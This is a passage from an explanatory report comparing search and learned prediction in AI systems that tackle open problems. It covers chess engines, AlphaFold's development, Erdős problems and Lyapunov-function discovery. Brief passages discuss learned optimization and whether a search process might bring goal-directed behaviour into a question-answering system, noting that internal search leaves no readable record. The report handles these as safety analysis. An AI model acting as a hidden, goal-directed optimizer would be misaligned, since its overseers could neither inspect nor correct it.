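# Whether answering open scientific and mathematical questions requires explicit hypothesis search

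## What does it mean to search for an answer rather than predict it?

Some artificial intelligence systems now answer open questions in science and mathematics in two broad ways, by predicting an answer or by searching for one. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for working out the shapes of proteins, mostly predicts. It computes a structure from a protein's sequence without building many rival structures and discarding the bad ones. DeepMind's FunSearch uses search. A model writes many small programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the best go into the next round. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, searches for mathematical proofs. Researchers disagree about how much of the recent success comes from search and how much from what a system had already learned, and about whether prediction alone could reach answers that no human has found.

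All of these systems contain neural networks. A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers, such as an encoded sentence or chess position, into another. Its output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, a program feeds it examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. In reinforcement learning, the network has no desired outputs to copy, so some procedure scores the outputs it produces, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. One run of a network from input to output is called a forward pass, and in most networks it takes a fixed number of computing steps,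 however hard the question is.

### Direct optimization and amortized prediction

Let x be a question, y a possible answer, and score(x, y) a number that measures how good the answer is. Direct optimization computes

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \ \text{score}(x, y),$$

the candidate with the highest score for this particular x. Only in small problems can a computer score every y. Practical methods generate some candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to choose one or to decide what to generate next, and that process is search. The candidates are hypotheses in a loose sense, which covers constructions, programs and proof steps as well as explanations of data.

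Amortized prediction evaluates a trained function once:

$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(x), \qquad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\text{loss}(f_{\theta'}(x),\, y^*(x))\big].$$

This formula still contains an optimization that takes a lot of computation, but it runs over the weights θ during training and averages over a whole distribution p of questions. After training, each new answer takes one evaluation. "Learned intuition" is an informal name for this. To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the word's use for computation to statistics. In one of Amos's examples, involving a model of handwritten digits, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

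Training can also work without known answers, because Amos describes a loss that scores the network's output directly, without the term y*(x). This matters for open questions, since otherwise a network could learn only from questions someone had already solved. The distribution p is a harder limit. According to Amos, networks that don't use the score after training work best when the solution varies predictably with the question, the answer is fairly small (hundreds or thousands of numbers), and the range of questions isn't too wide. A famous unsolved problem tends to make at least the first and last of these conditions hard to meet.

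The two methods would also give different results with unlimited computing power. Direct optimization would find the best-scoring answer, while a network trained on a fixed body of data would learn the best possible summary of that data, which may not contain the answer. This limit depends on the data being fixed, because a system can use search to generate new training data, which improves the summary too.

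### Factoring 8,051

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a high-school mathematics contest from around 1960 in which contestants had five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. The straightforward method is trial division, which tests the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, up to the square root of 8,051, which is just under 90. The first 22 primes fail, but the 23rd, 83, works, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. This is a direct search in which each candidate gets a score of yes or no.

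Someone with an eye for squares can skip nearly all of it:

$$8051 = 8100 - 49 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90 - 7)(90 + 7) = 83 \times 97.$$

Either way, one multiplication confirms the answer. Multiplication is the verifier here, a procedure that checks or scores a candidate regardless of where it came from. In other problems the verifier might be a proof checker or a laboratory experiment. Search is most useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one, as it does with large numbers. A computer can easily multiply two 100-digit factors, but finding them by trial division would take impractically long.

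The trick works quickly only when a number has two factors close to its square root, and Pomerance points out that only a small fraction of numbers do. For 2,041, another of his examples, the first square to try is 46². The first six differences are 75, 168, 263, 360, 459 and 560, and none of them is a square. The trick first succeeds on the fortieth attempt, with 85² − 72², whereas trial division finds the factor 13 at the sixth prime. The trick is therefore a search, but it succeeds on its first candidate for 8,051, and a search that short can be hard for an observer to tell from a very good intuition.

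Pomerance missed the problem, incidentally. He spent a couple of minutes looking for the clever way and started dividing too late.

### Why most systems do both

The usual remedy is to guide the search with intuition, as chess programs show most clearly. A network takes a position and outputs a policy, a set of probabilities over the possible next moves, and an estimate of who is winning. A search then explores continuations, mostly those the policy rates as likely, and uses the estimates to avoid playing every line out to the end. DeepMind's AlphaZero worked this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the time, and lost no games in their match.

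Good intuition shrinks the search, but that doesn't necessarily make it dispensable. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Leela rated 2292 when it played straight from its policy and 2858 when it searched 400 simulated continuations per move. With that gap, the stronger player should take about 96% of the points.

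Whether a chess network is "searchless" depends on how search is defined. The strongest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained runs once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. They reasonably describe this as using no explicit search, because the network doesn't explore the opponent's replies. By a strict definition, choosing this way is still a search over about 30 candidates, one move deep.

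### Where a search can happen

Training is itself a search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, class learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights for ones that do well. But this search finds a network rather than an answer to the open question, and it normally ends before that question is asked. Training may also draw on searches for actual answers. Ruoss and colleagues took their training labels from Stockfish, whose searches would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. Leela's network learned by imitating how often a tree search visited each move, and Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call its policy a "distilled approximation" of that search. When such a network answers in one pass, it draws on a great deal of earlier search.

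An ordinary program can also run the search by calling the model, sending each output to a verifier, and deciding what to try next. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, paired language models with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Their best system resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler loop that only alternated between writing and checking solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

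Language models can do something similar in writing, without an outer program. Many now write a chain of thought, in which they work through the problem before giving a final answer. The model may propose an approach, find a flaw in it, and turn back. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes both arrangements. In Tree of Thoughts, an external algorithm prompts the model for steps, prompts it again to evaluate them, and backtracks. In Stream of Search, researchers trained a model on written-out searches, including dead ends. Within a chain of thought, the model usually relies on its own judgment to evaluate steps, which is a weaker verifier than Lean.

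The last possibility is a search inside the forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, took Leela's policy network, with no search program attached, and examined its internal signals on difficult puzzles that it solved. A simple decoder trained on those signals predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When the team overwrote the signals on the square where that future move would land, the network's confidence in the correct first move dropped by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. So the network was using the information, at least on these puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that it also considers alternative lines, which goes further than looking ahead along one, and that it handles positions up to seven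 moves ahead.

Networks that loop come even closer to search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a language model that runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces any text. In 32% of cases, the model's internal probabilities converged on one answer and then shifted to another, and these reversals improved accuracy.

Only the outer program and the written chain of thought count as explicit search, because a person can read their candidates and evaluations. Search inside a forward pass leaves no such record. Hubinger and colleagues define optimization by a system's internal workings, so behavior alone won't reveal this search either. Their example is a bottle cap, which is effective at keeping water in but doesn't search.

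### How new an answer is

Open questions vary in how novel they are. The least novel are new instances of a familiar kind of question, such as the structure of one more protein or the best move in a game position that no one has reached before. Amortized prediction does well on these because thousands or millions of similar cases have already been solved.

It is harder to produce a new object that must pass a known test, as in factoring a large number or finding most counterexamples. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the reaction. Mathematicians already knew what would refute the conjecture, but not where to look for it.

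A new proof, concept or theory is usually the hardest kind of answer to search for. Lean can check a finished proof, but knowing that the first hundred steps are valid gives little indication of whether they will lead to a complete one. For a new concept, there may be no agreed test. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that a concept can be told apart from a counterexample because it is typically short and lets people prove results that nobody could prove before, while a counterexample is typically long and specific to its problem. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) instead considers whether a system can invent its own concepts and revise its own verifier, and in July 2026 it found no general AI system that clearly did both.

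The boundaries blur in practice. A counterexample to a claim about arbitrarily large sets needs a proof that it works. And a proof can be new without containing a new idea: *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, has a separate grade for established ingredients in a combination that appears new. (AI readers assigned the grades, and the later mathematical review did not repeat every literature search, so individual verdicts are provisional.)

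Judgments about what AI can do at each level also become outdated quickly. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) reported that there was still no generally accepted case of an AI making a discovery on its own, outside computational searches through a predetermined space. The unit distance counterexample came the next month. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude and published a Lean version of the proof the same day.

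### The dispute

One view gives most of the credit to search. *Brute intelligence*, an essay on AI and mathematics, notes that counterexamples are the kind of result a machine could find by repeatedly theorizing and testing. OpenAI's Noam Brown takes a similar view of computing power. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports his belief that more of it could solve problems on which the company's Astra model failed. But *Brute intelligence* also reports an objection from the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that brute force could not have found one of the 2026 counterexamples. If Tao is right, something learned must have narrowed the possibilities first. Another mathematician, Timothy Gowers, wants models to search differently. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes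 his suggestion that penalizing a model for exploring too many dead ends might make it search more as people do. (The title's contrast is out of date now that the record includes the Riemann hypothesis.) Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, doubts that current systems can form genuinely new concepts by any method. He told Semafor that his test is whether a model given only the evidence available to Einstein could arrive at relativity.

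Some safety researchers hope to get scientific answers from a system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system, built mainly on amortized prediction, with optional extra computation when a question is asked. If hard questions can be answered only by search, its designers will have to include a process that looks for whatever scores highest, and they will need to know whether that process also introduces goal-directed behavior.

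## How does AlphaFold predict a protein's structure without searching?

AlphaFold always predicts the same thing, the shape a protein takes. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of residues from a gene, but the structure is much harder to determine. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), an essay from inside Google DeepMind, gives the time and cost of the laboratory work for a single protein as up to several years and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

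In principle, physics determines the answer. The classical view, known as Anfinsen's dogma, is that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, and that this energy depends only on the sequence and the shape. Predicting the structure is then a case of direct optimization,

$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y \ E(x, y),$$

where x is the sequence, y is a complete shape and E(x, y) is its energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, name two obstacles. It is hard to write an energy function that is both accurate and cheap to compute, and even a perfect one would leave an astronomical number of shapes to search. Rosetta, a classical program of this type, samples shapes using an energy function that its designers wrote by hand. One common way to generate trial shapes is to assemble them from short fragments, and *Toward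 the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* puts the time for such a simulation at several hours to days per protein.

### The first AlphaFold still searched

DeepMind presented the first AlphaFold in 2018 at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. In this biennial contest, entrants predict structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

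The first AlphaFold learned its energy function and kept the minimization. A neural network took in the sequence, along with those of related proteins, and gave a probability for each possible distance between each pair of residues. The program turned these probabilities into a potential, a score that plays the part of an energy but applies to one protein only. *Deep Learning in Proteomics* lists its ingredients, which in simplified form add up to

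$$V(y) = -\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{p\big(d_{ij}(y) \mid x\big)}{p_{\text{ref}}\big(d_{ij}(y)\big)} + V_{\text{angles}}(y) + V_{\text{clash}}(y).$$

Here d_ij(y) is the distance between residues i and j in shape y, p is the network's prediction, and p_ref is a reference distribution shared by all proteins. V is therefore low when the network assigns the shape's distances a higher probability than the reference distribution does. Of the other two terms, one covers the predicted backbone angles and the other penalizes overlapping atoms. To find a shape, the program used gradient descent. It computed which small change in the angles would lower V fastest, made that change, and repeated until V stopped falling.

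Gradient descent counts as search, but a narrow kind that only moves downhill, so on a rugged landscape it gets stuck in a nearby dip. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, accurate distance predictions smooth the landscape enough to make the method work. DeepMind's team started with fragment assembly but found that gradient descent gave similar results in less time. The cruder search was good enough because the learned score had improved.

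The network trained on 29,427 proteins, according to *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold scored 52.8 in the category for proteins with no known structure to use as a model, while the runner-up scored 36.6. The score adds up how far each prediction stands above the average entry. According to CASP, 2018 was the first year in which entrants computed the correct fold for most proteins. Even so, Kohli writes that this version of AlphaFold was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful.

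### AlphaFold 2, step by step

For the 2020 contest, CASP14, DeepMind dropped the potential. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a new network that outputs the coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens.

Before the network runs, standard programs search databases for sequences related to the protein and line them up in a multiple sequence alignment, where each column holds corresponding positions in the chains. One of the databases, which the AlphaFold team built for this purpose, covers about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. This is a search in the everyday sense, but it retrieves data and doesn't propose structures. The programs also fetch a few known structures of related proteins, called templates, when any exist.

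If two residues are in contact in the folded protein, a mutation in one can put evolutionary pressure on the other to change as well. Two columns in the alignment that vary together therefore suggest that those positions are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

The first and largest part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks of layers that work on two tables of numbers. One table has a row for each sequence in the alignment and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to encode how the two lie relative to each other. Each block uses each table to update the other. It multiplies the numbers for two alignment columns, sums over all the sequences, and adds the result to the entry for that pair. The pair table then influences which columns the block combines when it updates the alignment table.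 The block also updates the pair table using triangles of residues. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the entry for A and C draws on the other two. Without a mechanism like this, the network could easily produce a set of distances that no three-dimensional object can have.

The structure module then turns the pair table into a shape. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and starts with all the pieces at the same point, facing the same way. It then moves and turns them over several rounds. Along the way, the pieces often separate in ways that a real chain couldn't. Jumper and colleagues deliberately allow this because it lets every part of the protein move at once. At the end, gradient descent on a conventional energy function fixes the remaining physical violations. Only this last step minimizes a physical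 energy, and it doesn't make the structure more accurate by the standard measures.

The network then feeds its output back in and runs again, which the team calls recycling. In the CASP14 version, the data went through the blocks four times in all. Recycling raised accuracy markedly.

The network also estimates how accurate each part of its predicted structure is. It learns to do this during training, when the experimentally determined structure is available for comparison. Each residue gets a confidence score called pLDDT, and a later addition, pTM, scores the overall shape. On 10,795 recently solved protein chains, the correlation between pLDDT and actual accuracy was 0.76.

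A single trained AlphaFold network predicts the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on one graphics processor. At the CASP14 prediction contest, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the roughly 1.4-ångström width of a carbon atom. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), by contest organizers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, reports that AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. It also reports almost no further improvement at CASP16 in 2024, probably because the remaining differences between predicted and experimental structures are about as large as the uncertainty in the experiments.

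### Is there a search inside the network?

To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate structure module to read out a structure after each of the 48 blocks. Four passes through the blocks gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For a bacterial transport protein called LmrP, the network had the right structure within the first few layers. For ORF8, a small protein from the COVID-19 virus, the structure changed several times and took nearly the full depth of the network to settle. They wrote that the network "searches and rearranges" parts of such proteins for many layers.

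It is still unclear whether this is a search. After the first few blocks, most trajectories show small, steady improvements to one structure, and recycling reruns the same layers without comparing alternatives. But the readout gives only one structure per block, so it wouldn't show competing candidates even if the network represented them.

Roney and Ovchinnikov approached the question from another direction. They suspected that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like an energy function, and that it needed the alignment mostly to find the right region of the landscape. To test this, they took the alignment away and gave the network a candidate structure, or decoy, in the slot meant for templates. They also blanked out the decoy's own amino acid sequence, because the network became overconfident when that sequence closely matched the target's. Then they scored each decoy by

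$$\text{score}(x, y) = \text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(y, \hat{y}),$$

where y is the decoy, ŷ is the structure that the network produced from it, and TM measures the similarity of two structures on a scale from 0 to 1. The last factor lowers the score when the output has drifted away from the decoy.

The test set had 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The rank correlation between this score and a decoy's true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.760 for the Rosetta energy function and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built specifically to judge structures. The decoys that AlphaFold ranked first had an average similarity of 0.933 to the true structures. When AlphaFold had to predict the same proteins with neither an alignment nor a decoy, the average similarity was only 0.408, so it could pick out good structures that it could not find on its own.

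Roney and Ovchinnikov propose that the alignment solves the global search problem by putting the network near the right answer, and that the later layers then act as an "unrolled optimizer", moving downhill on the learned energy surface for a fixed number of steps. If so, AlphaFold 2 does in one forward pass roughly what the first AlphaFold did with an outer program. The ranking result supports the first part of this explanation better than the second, because it shows that the network can score structures without an alignment, but not that its layers use the score to improve them. Roney and Ovchinnikov acknowledge that they use "energy" loosely, to mean any function that is lowest near the true structure, which need not be a physical free energy.

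They also tried adding an explicit search. One copy of AlphaFold generated structures, a second copy scored them, and gradient steps adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. Without any alignments, this search produced substantially better structures than ordinary AlphaFold for 50 of 123 proteins, but on some of the others it got stuck on poor structures with low scores. Search helped here because the network didn't have the alignments that usually give it a good starting point.

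### Many samples, one choice

AlphaFold 2 already involved a small search. For each protein, the team ran five trained networks and kept the prediction with the highest confidence.

AlphaFold 3 goes further. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the system to complexes in which proteins bind to each other, to DNA and RNA, or to small molecules. They replaced the structure module with a diffusion model. In training, this model receives atom positions with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A single run compares no candidates, so it isn't a search despite its many steps. But each run starts from different noise and can end in a different structure, which makes it easy to generate several and choose among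 them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \ c_\theta(x, y), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_N \sim p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here p_θ is the distribution the network samples from, and c_θ is the network's own confidence. By default, N is 25 because the whole network runs once for each of five random seeds and generates five diffusion samples per run.

A much larger N doesn't help much for most kinds of molecule, but antibodies bound to their targets are the exception. Abramson and colleagues tested 71 such complexes, none closely similar to the training data, and found that the quality of the top-ranked prediction was still rising at 1,000 seeds. The improvement from 5 seeds to 1,000 was statistically significant both for the share of correct predictions (p = 0.00002) and for the share of very accurate ones (p = 0.009). Cutting the diffusion samples from five per seed to one made no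 significant difference, so the benefit comes from rerunning the whole network.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that antibodies are probably hard because there is no evolutionary information across the interface. Proteins that work together in a cell often evolve together, so an alignment can record matching mutations in two proteins that bind, but it has no such record for an antibody and a virus protein. This fits well with Roney and Ovchinnikov's account. When the alignment can't point to the right region, the network has to find it through repeated attempts, and its learned score picks out the attempt that worked.

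Heavy sampling is affordable, at least for a few complexes at a time. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) puts the cost of running one AlphaFold 3 seed with five samples on a fairly large input at 8 to 16 cents, depending on the hardware. At that rate, 1,000 seeds would cost roughly $80 to $160.

Choosing the right candidate is a harder limit. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that the antibody predictions of OpenDDE, an open-source model, also improve with more seeds. It compares the model's own choice of sample with that of an "oracle" that knows the true structure and always picks the closest sample. With more samples, the oracle's choices improve faster than the model's, which means the model often generates a good structure but ranks another one above it. The model's ranking is itself a learned guess, so it can make this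 mistake, whereas a proof checker would not.

CASP16 tested heavy sampling more broadly. MassiveFold generated about 8,040 structures for each of many targets and gave them to all the entrants. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in general this didn't bring the best predictions closer to experiment, though it did help some of the weaker groups. For single proteins, methods for choosing among the structures worked well. AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores chose structures within about 0.02 of the best available, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, and the best independent methods came within about 0.05. It is more likely that the extra structures didn't help because predictions for most single proteins had little room to improve.

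Antibody complexes were again different. The most successful CASP16 team on these generated large numbers of candidate structures with several versions of AlphaFold, and added starting positions from a traditional physics-based docking program. But the results were poor for three of the eight targets, and the assessors couldn't tell how much the physics-based docking contributed to the team's success.

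The first news from CASP17, which concluded in Rome in November 2026, also suggests that choosing among candidate structures helps. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by 毛 and 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a system from a joint team at Nankai University and the national supercomputing center in Tianjin. The system runs several prediction engines in parallel to generate candidate structures, then evaluates them and selects one. It took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The report relies on information from the supercomputing center and gives rankings without scores. The system also uses additional evolutionary data, so selection may explain only part of its success.

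Researchers can also search over the predictor's inputs. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes a language model agent that reorganizes the alignment and reruns AlphaFold 3, generating 25 structures for each version. On one benchmark of 238 complexes, the agent submitted an average of 6.55 alignments per complex, including the default, and made about 115 calls to the language model. AlphaFold 3 therefore predicted about 160 structures per complex, as one component of an explicit search.

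### What the network draws on

AlphaFold relies on earlier work, mostly by people, much as the chess networks learned from other programs' searches. Its main training data come from the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit the structures they solve. By 2021 they had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, and Jumper and colleagues estimate that each took months to years. Even at three months each, that is about 25,000 years of work. Kohli lists this supply of data among the reasons protein folding suited AI, along with a clear measure of success and a vast space of possible structures.

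AlphaFold's input for an ordinary protein includes the results of evolution's long search over variants of that protein and its relatives. Mutations keep producing variants, natural selection removes most of those that no longer work, and the sequences in an alignment are among those that survived. AlphaFold uses these sequences both in training and for each new prediction, so it is a less pure example of learned intuition than it may seem.

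Training also included a round of generating and filtering. Jumper and colleagues used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences that had no experimental structure, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. The new network was considerably more accurate, and the gain came from the earlier network's predictions and confidence estimates rather than from new experimental structures.

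*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) gives some idea of how much the stored results matter. In this benchmark, general-purpose coding agents had to predict CASP16 structures without any specialized neural network. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 out of 100 with access to sequence and structure databases, and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close relative of known structure, but averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score where no template matched. Hand-written energy functions helped little. Rosetta and a traditional force field were barely better than chance at identifying the better of an agent's two attempts at a protein. Rosetta did much better in Roney and Ovchinnikov's test, probably because ranking thousands of decoys of widely varying quality is easier than choosing between two attempts by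 the same agent.

RNA also folds, but laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. The Protein Data Bank added only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. At CASP16, deep learning did no better on RNA than traditional methods, and almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the shortage of training data the most likely reason, although RNA structures may also be inherently harder to predict.

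### Where prediction fails

AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while having more than about 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues showed the effect by withholding two large databases of sequences, many of them from environmental samples. Removing either database lowered the average CASP14 score by less than a point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because a few proteins lost 20 points or more. AlphaFold 3 also does worse on proteins with few known relatives. CASP16 showed little effect of this kind, but it included very few such proteins. The main obstacle there was size. Of the 21 structures whose best prediction scored below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues.

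Some of AlphaFold 3's errors break basic rules of chemistry. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and the model receives the correct form as part of its input. In a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, it still got the form wrong 4.4% of the time, even though the ranking formula penalized this mistake. It also sometimes places atoms, and in extreme cases entire chains, on top of each other. A physical energy function would rule out such a structure, because overlapping atoms have enormous energy. Abramson and colleagues generate several structures and penalize the ones with overlaps when choosing among them, which makes the problem rarer but doesn't eliminate it. The diffusion model also tends to produce ordered structure in regions that are disordered. To counter this, the team trained it partly on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which represents such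 regions as long, loose loops.

Proteins with more than one shape are a deeper problem, because the energy formula assumes a single answer. Cereblon, a protein that helps mark other proteins for disposal, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when it holds certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases, and ten samples of the unbound protein were all closed. More seeds are unlikely to fix this, because they draw from the same learned distribution, and the network almost never generates the open shape. Changing the input may work better. Abramson and colleagues note that researchers got more varied structures from earlier versions by resampling the alignment.

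CASP16 included ten targets with several distinct shapes, and the assessors counted five partial successes. Predictors produced accurate structures of a previously unknown state for only one target. It was a porin, a barrel-shaped protein that bends some of its strands inward to touch the molecule it binds, and the Protein Data Bank already contained structures of distant relatives in the same state.

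## How far does one-pass prediction reach beyond its training cases?

AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining. For some mathematical problems, a program can generate the solved examples, even when nobody knows a general method of solution. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) generated such examples for a question about stability that dates from 1892, and trained a network on them to guess the answers.

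### Lyapunov functions

A dynamical system is a set of equations for how some quantities change over time, such as the positions and speeds of the planets. In the form ẋ = f(x), x lists the quantities and f(x) gives their rates of change. Suppose that f(0) = 0, so a system that starts at 0 stays there. The system is stable at 0 if it also stays close to 0 forever whenever it starts close enough. Simulation can't prove this, because there are infinitely many starting points and no last moment to check. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that it is enough to find one function V with these properties:

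$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0, \qquad V(x) \to \infty \ \text{ as } \|x\| \to \infty.$$

∇V lists the slope of V along each coordinate, so ∇V(x)·f(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. V is like height in a bowl whose lowest point is at 0. The system never moves uphill, so if it starts near the bottom, it stays near the bottom.

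Later mathematicians proved that large classes of stable systems have a Lyapunov function, but their proofs don't show how to find one. Software can find one for some small polynomial systems by searching for a function V such that V and −∇V·f are both sums of squares, and therefore never negative. The computation grows very quickly with the number of equations, and no method is known for systems in general.

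Alfarano and colleagues got around this by working backward. They first picked a random V with a single lowest point at 0, then built a system to go with it:

$$f(x) = -\big(h_i(x)^2 \, \partial_i V(x)\big)_{i=1,\dots,n} + \sum_j g_j(x)\, e^j(x), \qquad e^j(x) \cdot \nabla V(x) = 0.$$

The functions h and g are random. The first term moves the system toward lower values of V, and the vectors e^j move it in directions that keep V constant. The e^j terms therefore drop out of the dot product of f and ∇V, which equals −Σ h_i²(∂_iV)². This is never positive, so V is a Lyapunov function by construction.

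For example, take V = x² + 2y², whose slopes are 2x and 4y. A sideways vector is (4y, −2x). Setting both h's to 1 and g to x gives

$$\dot{x} = -2x + 4xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -4y - 2x^2.$$

Deriving these equations from V takes a minute, but someone who sees only the equations has to guess V. The program also expands and simplifies every system, because otherwise the network could learn to spot leftover pieces of V instead of solving the problem.

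The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It reads the equations as a string of symbols and writes V one symbol per forward pass. In the simplest setting, it always takes the most probable symbol, producing one guess. The team also used beam search, which extends the 50 most probable partial formulas side by side and produces up to 50 guesses. A stable system can have infinitely many Lyapunov functions, so a correct guess may differ from the original V. A separate program therefore checks whether each guess meets the conditions, and a system counts as solved if any guess passes.

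On held-out systems of the same kind as its training data, each network scored as follows:

| Training and test systems | One guess | Fifty guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, built backward | 99% | 100% |
| Non-polynomial, built backward | 77% | 87% |
| Polynomial, solved by software | 81% | 88% |

To check whether these scores only showed that the network had learned to undo the construction, the team took the network trained on backward-built polynomial systems and tested it on random ones that the software had solved. It found a valid function for 73% of them, which rules out that explanation.

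The team then tried systems that nobody had solved. They generated 100,000 random systems in each of three groups and threw out those that a quick test showed to be unstable. With 50 guesses per system, the best networks found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of the polynomial systems with two or three equations, 10.1% of those with up to five, and 12.7% of the non-polynomial systems. The sum-of-squares software found them for 1.1% and 0.7% of the two polynomial groups and can't handle non-polynomial systems. Many of the remaining systems are probably unstable and so have no Lyapunov function. The success rate on solvable systems could therefore be much higher, but no one can calculate it because no general test for stability exists.

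The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Twenty-five first-year master's students each had 30 minutes for three polynomial systems, and together they solved 7 of the 75 (9%). The network solved 84% of the set these systems came from, with 50 guesses and a checker. Professional mathematicians would presumably have done better than the students.

Search added up to ten percentage points on the held-out systems. The team reports only the 50-guess results for the new discoveries, so how much search contributed to them is unknown. Search took 13.9 seconds per system, including checking, compared with 2.6 seconds for a single guess and about 15 minutes for the software. Verified solutions also helped as training data. When the team added 1,000 of them from random systems, success on new random systems rose from 11.7% to 13.5% in the smaller group and from 9.6% to 11.9% in the larger one.

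Alfarano and colleagues suggest that the network may have a kind of "super-intuition", but they don't claim that it reasons. "Super-intuition" seems a fair description of the one-guess results. They are one of the best cases for learned intuition, because the answers are new mathematical objects that pass an exact test.

### Predicting the results of experiments

No program can generate solved examples of neuroscience experiments, but the published literature contains many. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models had learned enough from that literature to predict new findings. Its benchmark, BrainBench, has 200 test cases written by neuroscientists. Each pairs the abstract of a 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* article with a copy that has the same background and methods but a different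 result. The copy might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn a decrease into an increase. The task is to pick the real abstract.

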